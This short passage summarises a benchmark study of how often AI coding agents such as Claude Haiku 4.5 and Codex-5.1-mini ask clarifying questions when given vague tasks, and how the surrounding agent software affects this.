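Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but not as the intended action became less clear. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the share of runs with a question rose from 30% for the clearest orders to 63% for fairly vague ones, then fell to 50% for the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question, such as which of three branches to delete, whereas a vague intention gives it nothing concrete to ask about.

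UnderspecBench doesn't vary how much change the user wants, so it can't show how often an agent would ask "how low?" when told to reduce latency. But a missing standard seems closer to a vague intention than to an unclear target, because the agent has no list of candidates to choose from. The agent could create a list by doing the easy work before it asks. "Shall I stop at 240 ms or work about 12 more hours to cut another 15 ms?" is as easy to answer as a question about branches, though nobody seems to have tested whether agents would ask it.

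How often a model asks also depends on the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 32% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but in only 11% in another program, OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a tool for it, and they recommend that agent software include such a tool.
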